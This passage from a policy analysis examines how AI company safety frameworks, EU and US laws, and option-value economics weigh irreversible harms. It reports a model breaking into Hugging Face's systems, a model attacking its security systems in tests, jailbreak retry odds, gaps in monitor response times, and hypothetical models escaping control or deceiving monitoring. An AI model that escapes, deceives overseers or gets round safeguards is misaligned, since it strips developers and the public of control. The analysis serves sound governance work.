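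The test compares expected benefit with expected harm, so it gives permanent harm the right weight only if the harm estimate does. It also mostly compares what happens if the company takes part with what happens if it doesn't. A third option is to develop the same models more slowly, which might keep most of the benefits while giving researchers time to find a risk of permanent harm.

Anthropic argues that slowing down alone could make the world less safe. Until February 2026, it had committed to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable absolute level whatever its competitors did, though it allowed itself an exception if they fell short. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped the implied promise to pause if the company couldn't meet that standard. Anthropic now argues that catastrophic risk depends on the whole industry, and that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue,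 the careless ones will set the pace and the rest will lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy.

This is a collective action problem, in which each company would be willing to take precautions if the others did, but loses out by taking them alone. It leads Anthropic to consider marginal risk, the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems pose anyway. Whether staying at the frontier reduces the total depends on how competitors respond. Suppose that each of five companies has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, and one of them is deciding whether to leave:

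| The company's choice and its effect | Risk from each of the other four | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Stays, with no effect on the others | 1 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Stays, and its example makes the others safer | 0.7 percent | 3.7 percent |
| Stays, and competition makes the others rush | 1.2 percent | 5.7 percent |

With these figures, the company would have to cut each competitor's risk by about a quarter to justify staying. Anthropic also acknowledges effects in the other direction. Its August report covered ways its work speeds up other developers, for instance when they train their own models on its models' outputs without permission.

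Marginal risk is a better guide to the danger of weapons misuse than to the danger of losing control of a model. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so a second equally helpful model may add little risk. But if two companies could each lose control of a model, the second adds another chance of permanent harm. Each of the five companies in the example could also say that it added only about one percentage point, and the total risk would still be 4.9 percent.

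Anthropic has some protection against overlooking the total risk from all developers. In February it defined absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution, the marginal risk, is small. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead, but if marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to do so, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic has no similar step for permanent harms.

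In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI accept that the collective action problem is real but object to dropping the pause commitment, which they say makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and a report that admits to high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. Other companies may follow by weakening their own commitments without becoming more open. If the problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

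Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favorably as they studied it, particularly because the risk reports and a new public roadmap of safety goals make Anthropic more open, though both documents still rely largely on the company's own reporting. The loss of the pause commitment worries them less than it worries others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Williams and Freund prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise it would probably break. That is a good reason to drop the promise, but it doesn't make the remaining risk more acceptable.

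Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause. Neither commitment covers the situation where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which may be when a permanent catastrophe is most likely.

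The collective-action argument also relies on a kind of irreversibility, the possibility that a company that slows down will not regain its influence. A lasting loss of influence is plausible after a pause of several years but much less so after one of a few weeks.

### Pausing and releasing Astra

In the summer of 2026, after its model broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This type of training rewards a model for good results. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra before confirming the rating, as its uncertainty rule recommends.

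The largest training run stayed on hold for longer, until OpenAI introduced new security requirements and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI still held back some smaller experimental runs. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was Critical. These delays cost money, but OpenAI could end them whenever it chose.

OpenAI also changed what happens when a monitor flags a model during training or testing. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams then have 30 minutes to prove that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

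The burden of proof is on those who want the job to continue, which makes sense because staff can restart a job they paused by mistake but may be unable to undo the damage from a dangerous one. The weakness is that if each step takes the full 30 minutes, a job could run for an hour after the monitor first detected something. That may be soon enough to stop a slow theft of data, but too late if a model needs only a few minutes to break into an outside system.

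For the released version of Astra, OpenAI planned classifiers that automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity. Anthropic has also tried to keep its decisions reversible. It first limited Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, to uses where it had better controls, and Axios reported that the company had no plans to release the model. But Anthropic did not pause as OpenAI had, because it argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

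OpenAI approved Astra's release because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In tests designed to lead models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks 56 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests that used tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

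An attacker can try again after a refusal. With a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, ten independent attempts would have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915^10) of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further defences, including classifiers and closer monitoring of high-risk accounts. It also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. When OpenAI (2026) released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, it could still withdraw anyone's access, but it could not take back an attack method that a user had already saved.

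## How laws and standards weigh harms that cannot be undone

Laws and standards mention reversibility more often than companies' rules for accepting a risk do, but its effect varies widely. In one European rule, it determines whether a company has to report an incident. In others, it is one of several factors that assessors must consider, with no set weight. The two US state laws on frontier AI leave it out and use the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage instead.

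### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines risk in the usual way, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It bans some practices and imposes duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or controlling a power grid. Article 7 allows the European Commission to add a use to the high-risk list if it is at least as risky as those already listed, and sets out eleven criteria for judging this, including how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome.

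The same criterion adds that an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Legislators presumably wanted to stop companies from arguing that an appeals process makes any mistake harmless. But the Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so the criterion is a reason to add every candidate and can't help the Commission choose between them. If an AI system refuses someone a benefit on discriminatory grounds and a clerk corrects the decision the next morning, the outcome counts as no more reversible than a death.

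Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can disregard, override or reverse their output. A recruiter could then reinstate an applicant whom the system rejected. But reversing an output doesn't always reverse the harm. If a system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and a doctor misses a disease as a result, correcting the rating six months later may not save the patient.

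The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the definition of risk and Articles 7 and 14 unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), these rules will apply to listed uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028.

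### When only irreversible damage counts

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains which incidents qualify, and permanence plays a different part for each kind of harm:

| Harm | Latest report after the provider becomes aware | Role of permanence |
|---|---|---|
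| Death | 10 days | No separate test |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | None, since temporary impairments also count |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The disruption must be irreversible |
| Breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | None, but the breach must be large in scale |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | One factor in judging how serious the harm is |

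Under the AI Act, disruption to infrastructure is the only category of harm that has to be irreversible to count as a serious incident. The OECD uses the same phrase, "serious and irreversible disruption", in its definition of a serious AI incident. But the OECD also defines ordinary AI incidents, which include reversible disruptions. The AI Act does not require anyone to report those.

The Commission interprets "irreversible" fairly broadly. A disruption can qualify if it forces people to rebuild physical infrastructure, destroys specialised equipment that is hard to replace, or contaminates water, soil or air. It can also qualify if it corrupts essential records that nobody can reliably reconstruct, or disables a power substation that would take years to replace. Most of these losses are irreversible only in the relative sense, since the substation, for example, is eventually replaced.

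Requiring irreversibility could delay a report. Suppose an AI system damages a large transformer, and engineers need ten days to find out whether they can repair it. Read literally, Article 73 gives the provider two days from learning of a *serious* incident, and the damage doesn't legally count as serious until the engineers know it is irreversible. The report could then arrive on day 12. The European Commission's draft guidance would prevent this by having providers file an initial report if they still don't know after two days. This is sensible, because an unnecessary report adds only some paperwork, but the guidance doesn't change the wording of the law. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December.

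The irreversibility requirement also means that authorities may never hear of some incidents. If engineers repair the transformer after five weeks, the disruption was reversible, and the provider doesn't have to report it unless the incident also caused one of the other harms in the table. This is a poor way to learn about permanent harms, because a serious failure that was repaired may be the best available warning of them.

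Other EU laws partly make up for this. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, operators of essential services must send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. This includes any incident that has caused or could cause severe operational disruption, whether or not the disruption is reversible. Government agencies may therefore hear about the transformer sooner than the AI Act would require.

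But they may not be the agencies that supervise AI. Because power, water and transport operators already report under NIS2 and a similar directive, the draft guidance limits AI Act reports in those sectors to breaches of fundamental rights. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system that manages power shortages keeps cutting off low-income areas, and its provider must report this under the AI Act. If the same system destroyed a substation, the provider would apparently not have to report it under the Act. The two-day rule would therefore hardly ever apply to the systems most likely to cause irreversible disruption. Elsewhere, the draft also treats an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption.

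### The EU code for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties under the AI Act. They can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. The code is voluntary. The European Parliament explains that following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following an official EU standard would. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models.

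The code's safety chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. It lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" as a characteristic of such risks, and defines this as creating "persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", or permanent changes. The definition therefore includes relative irreversibility as well as permanent change.

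Reversibility is only a "contributing" characteristic, along with five others such as how fast a risk can materialise and whether it can set off other risks. The essential characteristics are that the risk comes from advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely. Companies that sign the code must also assess four risks regardless of these characteristics: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Reversibility can therefore affect only whether a company adds other risks to its list, such as AI concentrating power in a few hands.

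Once a company has identified a risk, it must estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The code allows it to express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another suitable format. One example is a matrix that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and another example combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. None of the examples separately indicates whether the harm would be permanent. A company could include permanence in its severity estimate, but a euro figure would not show whether it had.

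The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, normally using risk tiers defined by what the model can do. This decision must take into account what the company learned when it identified the risk, so a company that noted a risk as irreversible can't ignore that finding. But the code doesn't specify how the finding should affect the decision. If two risks have the same probability and estimated damage, but only one is irreversible, a company may put both in the same tier and accept both on the same terms.

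The code's safety margin gives companies some room to treat permanent and reversible harms differently. Signatories must leave a margin that is "appropriate" for each risk and allows for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. A company could reasonably use a wider margin for permanent harms, for example by applying its strongest safeguards one tier earlier, because it couldn't undo the harm if its estimate was wrong, but the code doesn't require this. The preamble also says that signatories should resolve doubts about which risks are systemic by considering the probability and severity of harm and the legal definition of systemic risk. Neither test mentions reversibility.

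One of the code's suggested safeguards deals directly with an irreversible decision, the release of a model's weights. Companies can give people access to a model in stages and withhold its weights at first. The code's reporting rules are less suited to such decisions. A company must normally give the EU's AI Office its full safety report by the time it puts a model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the report may arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends a shorter report without delay explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. A three-week delay may do little damage if the model stays on the company's own servers. But if the company has published the weights, thousands of people could download the model before the AI Office receives the full test results.

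### Counting deaths and dollars

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

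Suppose a model copies itself to servers around the world, where nobody can shut it down. It hurts no one in the first year and steals nothing of value. Whether the developer would have to report this to California depends on four definitions of a "critical safety incident":

| Kind of incident under SB 53 | Does the escape qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or removes the model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or injury | No, because nobody is hurt |
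| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because there are no mass casualties or billion-dollar losses |
| Loss of control causes death or injury | No, because nobody is hurt |
| The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly |

The fourth definition matters most here, because it requires neither death nor injury. A model that hid its preparations from its developer's monitoring would probably meet the first half of the definition, but the definition would not apply if the model escaped without deceiving anyone. It also excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, and it requires an increase in "catastrophic risk", so the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion apply here too. The developer could reasonably argue that an escaped model makes such a disaster more likely. That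 argument would be harder to make if the foreseeable result was a permanent loss of human influence with no mass deaths or large property losses.

The law does more about loss of control before an incident than after one. Catastrophic risk refers to what could happen, so a developer must consider that a model could dangerously escape control even if no model has ever hurt anyone. Large developers must explain how they manage risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months. These duties leave out slow changes that involve no single incident, such as people gradually handing decisions to AI systems.

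New York's RAISE Act also relies on counts. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that this version was narrower than California's law in another way, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Few people would call a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening probable, even though that chance is enormous if the disaster is unrecoverable.

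The June 2025 version, however, defined incidents more broadly. It covered the theft or escape of model weights if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt and the model deceived no one. The escape in the example would have been much more likely to qualify. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

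The EU code covers a model's escape more directly. It treats a model's removal of its own weights from secure storage as a serious cybersecurity breach, which companies must report within five days even if no one is hurt. Its definition of loss of control is similar to OpenAI's and doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. The five-day deadline is odd because companies must report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure within two days, although a missing copy of a model may be harder to recover than a substation is to rebuild.

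Numbers in a law are useful because a company can work out in advance whether it has to act, and a court can check afterwards. "Irreversible" is vaguer, and the Commission needed a list of examples to explain it. But a rule about lost control can be definite without counting casualties. For example, a law could require a report whenever a developer knows of a running copy of its model that it hasn't been able to shut down within 48 hours. That would be easier to check than whether an incident had materially increased the risk of 50 deaths.

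California has no routine process for reconsidering its definition of catastrophic risk. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Severe and irremediable harms first

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, take a different approach from the matrix. They apply to all companies but are not legally binding. Under Principle 24, a company that can't address all its harmful effects on human rights at once should start with those that are "most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". According to the commentary on another principle, severity depends on an impact's scale (how grave it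 is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediable character. An impact is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a situation equivalent to the one before it.

Permanence can therefore make a harm more severe, and it can also make a harm more urgent if the chance to prevent or repair it is about to disappear. Giving priority to urgent harms is consistent with expected value. Suppose a company has one team of engineers and two faults to fix, each of which takes a week. A hiring system is wrongly rejecting applicants, which causes 10 units of harm a week until someone fixes it. Another model has a flaw that will cause 100 units of permanent harm if the company publishes the weights next week as planned. Fixing the hiring system first would lead to 10 + 100 = 110 units of harm. Fixing the other model first would lead to only 20, from two weeks of wrongful rejections.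 The company should fix the other model first because, after a week's delay, it could no longer prevent the permanent harm.

The rule about severity can conflict with expected value. The UN human rights office's guide to the principles explains that in human rights work, unlike on an ordinary risk map, a low probability doesn't offset high severity. Suppose one AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 people, and another has a 50 percent chance of wrongly stopping benefit payments to 20,000 people for a month. The expected harm is 0.01 deaths from the first and 10,000 people without payments from the second. Even if a month without payments were only a ten-thousandth as bad as a death, the second system's expected harm would be 100 times larger. A company that prioritized severity would still probably address the risk of deaths first.

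Putting severity first protects rare, permanent harms from the errors that make risk matrices rank them too low. It also removes a company's easiest excuse for ignoring these harms, that they are unlikely. But the principles set no probability below which a severe harm stops taking priority, so a company that followed the order strictly could spend its time on very remote dangers while common and serious ones continued. The principles partly avoid this problem because they govern only the order of work, and the company is still supposed to deal with every harmful impact eventually.

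The principles also don't separate irreversible harms from unrecoverable ones. Scope distinguishes a single death from human extinction only by the number of people affected, not by whether anyone is left to rebuild. That was reasonable for rules about mines, factories and supply chains, which don't threaten whole civilisations.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adapted these ideas for AI in a method called HUDERIA (2024). Assessors consider the scale, scope, probability and reversibility of a system's possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because reversibility is a separate variable, they have to consider it, which a matrix doesn't require. The method's coverage of democracy also includes harms that casualty counts miss, such as citizens losing trust in elections. HUDERIA is optional guidance for governments that join the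 Council's treaty on AI. The treaty requires them to consider the severity and probability of possible impacts, but doesn't explicitly require them to consider reversibility.

### Guidance from the United States and China

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. It recommends that organisations prioritise risks by impact, likelihood, and the resources or methods available to deal with them. Neither the definition nor the recommendation mentions reversibility. The framework notes that harms can be short-term or long-term, and it advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely if catastrophic risks are present. An organisation that treated permanent loss of control as catastrophic would therefore have a reason to stop, but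 it would have to make that classification itself.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, is also guidance. It puts more emphasis on loss of control than the first version, and grades risks by where people use an AI system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it, but not by whether the harm can be reversed. The scale of use may partly capture reversibility, since a system that millions of people depend on is harder to withdraw, but a small research model with no customers could also do permanent damage if it escaped.

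Future standards for frontier AI could include reversibility from the start. In a memo comparing company frameworks with international standards, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that new standards connect every threshold to severity and likelihood. They also suggest criteria for deciding which risks to cover, "such as plausibility, severity, measurability, and immediacy". These resemble OpenAI's entry tests, except that OpenAI's fifth test accepts harms that are either immediate or irremediable, and the memo lists only immediacy. The list is not meant to be complete, but a standards committee that copied it unchanged would drop the one part of OpenAI's tests that allows slow, permanent harms to qualify.

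The legal effect of reversibility in each instrument is as follows:

| Instrument | Where reversibility appears | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 7 | Criterion for adding high-risk uses | Binding on the Commission, but gives the same answer for every candidate |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to reverse a system's output | Binding on providers once the high-risk rules apply |
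| EU AI Act, Articles 3 and 73 | "Serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure | Binding; determines whether the disruption counts as a serious incident and sets a two-day deadline |
| EU Code of Practice | Contributing characteristic of systemic risk; two-day deadline for irreversible disruption | Voluntary; can add risks to a company's list, but has no set weight when the company decides what to accept |
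| California's SB 53 | Not in its definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incidents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not in its threshold of casualties and dollars | None |
| UN Guiding Principles | Part of severity, and a reason to act sooner | Not binding; affects which harms companies should deal with first |
| HUDERIA | One of four risk variables | Not binding; assessors have to consider it if they use the method |
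| NIST framework | Not in its definition of risk or its rule for setting priorities | None |
| China's framework 2.0 | Not among its three grading factors | None |

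## Option value: what it is worth to keep a choice open

None of the company policies or laws described so far puts a figure on irreversibility. Economists have had a way to calculate one since 1974, when they asked what a government gives up by developing wild land that it can never restore. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry published the same year found that a government that expects to learn more about the land's value should be slower to develop it, even if the government is not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of leaving the land alone quasi-option value.

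### The value of learning before an irreversible step

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains option value with a two-period example. In the first period, a decision-maker either takes an irreversible step or holds back. Anyone who holds back can still take the step in the second period, and by then may know more about its consequences.

In simplified form, let A be the first-period payoff from holding back. Let B be the second-period payoff from taking the step then, which is uncertain and may be negative, and let the payoff from never taking it be zero. Someone who will learn B in time takes the step only if B is positive, so holding back is worth

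A + E[max(B, 0)]

where E means the average over all the possible values of B. Someone who will learn nothing has to decide on the average alone, so holding back is worth

A + max(E[B], 0)

Quasi-option value is the difference between the two:

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

It is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. It is zero if nothing they could learn would change their decision.

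Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them now yields 10 in each of two periods if the model is safe. Holding them back yields 4 in the first period, from customers who use the model on the developer's servers, and nothing in the second unless the developer then publishes. There is a 20 percent chance that the model will prove dangerous in the second period, causing a loss of 60 if the weights are public and no loss if they are not.

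| | First period | Second period if safe (80 percent) | Second period if dangerous (20 percent) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 10 | −60 | 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 |
| Hold back and learn nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hold back and learn whether it is safe | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 + 8 = 12 |

A developer that learns nothing should not publish in the second period either, because the expected payoff would be 8 − 12 = −4. Quasi-option value is therefore 12 − 4 = 8, which is enough to reverse the choice. Releasing now yields 6, which is more than the 4 from holding back without learning but less than the 12 from holding back with learning.

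If the information arrives only with probability q, holding back is worth 4 + 8q, which is more than 6 when q is above 0.25. If q is zero, the developer should release now, even though the possible harm is just as permanent. Option value gives permanence extra weight only when someone is likely to learn something useful, so it adds little weight to permanent harms that nobody knows how to test for.

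Holding back can be the better choice even when tests are imperfect. If the tests pass every safe model but catch only a share s of dangerous ones, and the developer publishes every model that passes, holding back is worth 4 + 8 − 12(1 − s) = 12s. This is more than the value of releasing now if the tests catch more than half of the dangerous models.

As in the earlier example of a hidden flaw, waiting is better only because the harm is permanent. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model in time, releasing at once would be worth 10 + 8 = 18. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when a developer plans to publish the weights than when it plans to give customers access through its own servers.

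### A second option value from finance

Business economists developed a similar idea by treating an investment as a financial option, a right to buy that the holder can use now or later. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from the premise that, for most investments, a company can't recover the money once it is spent but can delay spending it. A 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Pindyck popularized the approach, and Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) examines how its option value relates to the environmental one.

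They are not the same. As Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, puts it, quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has held back. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of holding back for someone who will learn. It compares the best available plan with the best plan for someone who must act now or never:

max(6, 12) − max(6, 4) = 6

In the release example, quasi-option value is 8 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 6. The difference of 2 is how much more releasing now is worth than never releasing, which the developer gives up by waiting.

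Confusing quasi-option value with the Dixit-Pindyck value can lead to the wrong decision. A positive Dixit-Pindyck value is enough to justify waiting. Quasi-option value justifies waiting only if, together with any gain from postponing the step without learning anything, it exceeds the net benefit of acting now. Suppose the chance of learning is only 20 percent. Quasi-option value is then 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the gain from postponing without learning is zero because a later release without new information would lose money on average. The developer should still release now, because 1.6 is less than the 2 it would give up by waiting. The Dixit-Pindyck value in this case is zero.

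Neither value should be added to a calculation that already includes the option to wait. The 12 in the table already accounts for what the developer would do with the information, so adding 8 to it would count the value of that information twice.

### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

When the prospect of learning more leads people to keep more options open, economists call this the irreversibility effect. It always holds for all-or-nothing choices like the one in the example. But many decisions about AI are matters of degree, such as how many customers to serve or how much computing power to use. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when people can choose any level of development.

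*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains Larry Epstein's general 1980 test for whether people should do more or less of an activity today when they expect better information tomorrow. Let x be the amount of the activity today, and J the best expected payoff tomorrow, given x and what people then believe about the risk. The slope of J with respect to x is how much one more unit today would raise or lower that payoff. Better information makes people's later beliefs vary more, because good news makes them more confident and bad news makes them more worried. If the slope is a concave function of those beliefs, this extra variation lowers its average, so people should do less of the activity today. If the slope is convex, they should do more.

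Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich applied this test to risk-averse people in 2000. For small risks, they found that the prospect of learning justifies doing less of a damaging activity today if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence means how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people save. In a standard model where γ measures risk aversion, prudence is proportional to γ + 1 and risk aversion to γ, so the condition is γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1.

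Economists often use values of γ above 1, in which case the prospect of learning could justify more of the damaging activity now. People who will know more later can respond better then, so they have less need to make sacrifices in advance. For people who strongly dislike uneven consumption, this can matter more than keeping options open.

Researchers disagree about how often the irreversibility effect fails. Narain and colleagues argue that the conditions for it are sufficient but not necessary, so it may hold even when they are not met. They think the real exceptions are special cases that are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another, and holds if information is worth more to people who have more flexibility. These findings matter for deciding how fast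 to expand a technology, because expecting to know more soon is not automatically a reason to go slower. They don't change the advice on publishing a given model's weights, since the weights are either public or not.

### Waiting has permanent costs too

Option value can also favour delaying a precaution because, as Sunstein noted, money spent on cutting emissions is a sunk cost. The economist Charles Kolstad studied this problem in climate policy in the 1990s. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay both emissions and spending on cuts. The net effect depends on whether excess emissions or unnecessary spending would be the worse mistake.

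An AI company that waits may also lose its lead permanently, which is part of Anthropic's case against pausing unilaterally. The largest claimed harm from waiting, however, is loss of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

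His simplest model counts only the life expectancy of people now alive. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. With it, they have 1,400, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, the acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

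Being willing to accept a large risk doesn't mean launching straight away, because safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. Some of the optimal delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are as follows:

| Initial risk of catastrophe | Risk falls 1 percent a year | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
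| 20 percent | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The eight-month delay is easy to check with rough arithmetic. If a 20 percent risk falls by a tenth in a year, to 18 percent, waiting that year saves an average of 2 people in every 100. But 1 person in 40 dies during the year, and 80 percent of them would have survived a launch at its start. That is also 2 in every 100, so waiting the year has almost no net benefit.

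Valuing future years less makes waiting more attractive, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the eight months become 2.6 years.

The benefit of these delays is mostly a safer system, rather than more information about it. In a later model, Bostrom adds safety tests, and the best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. He also expects safety progress to be fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment. He draws no policy conclusion from this, partly because a badly run pause could push work into secret military programmes or end in a sudden, riskier jump in capability.

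Bostrom shows that delay can lead to deaths, but his basic model treats a 50 percent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of half the population, because the expected loss of life-years is the same. Society could recover from losing half its people but not from extinction. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so the model is little help in judging how much delay the risk of an unrecoverable harm would justify.

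### Models of how fast to adopt AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the logic of waiting and learning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, it then causes lasting damage in every sector that uses it, and some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

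In their numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and each sector that has adopted the new technology by then has a 50 percent chance of being unable to abandon it. The annual damage ranges from one to five times the sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still coming falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best plan is to adopt slowly at first, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up as the probability of a disaster falls.

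This takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. A faster-improving technology should therefore spread more slowly, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. At their discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year is worth 1 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times its first-year amount, while one that grows by 3.8 percent a year is worth 500 times its first-year amount.

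The 60-year figure is fragile because it depends on a discount rate barely above the growth rate. With a discount rate of 6 percent and the other figures unchanged, the faster-growing technology would reach every sector after about 24 years. The surprising result also holds only if damages are large. In sectors where the technology would still produce more than it destroyed after a disaster, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

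Unregulated companies in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector could correct this, but it would require detailed knowledge of the harm each sector might cause. Banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date is simpler and also helps.

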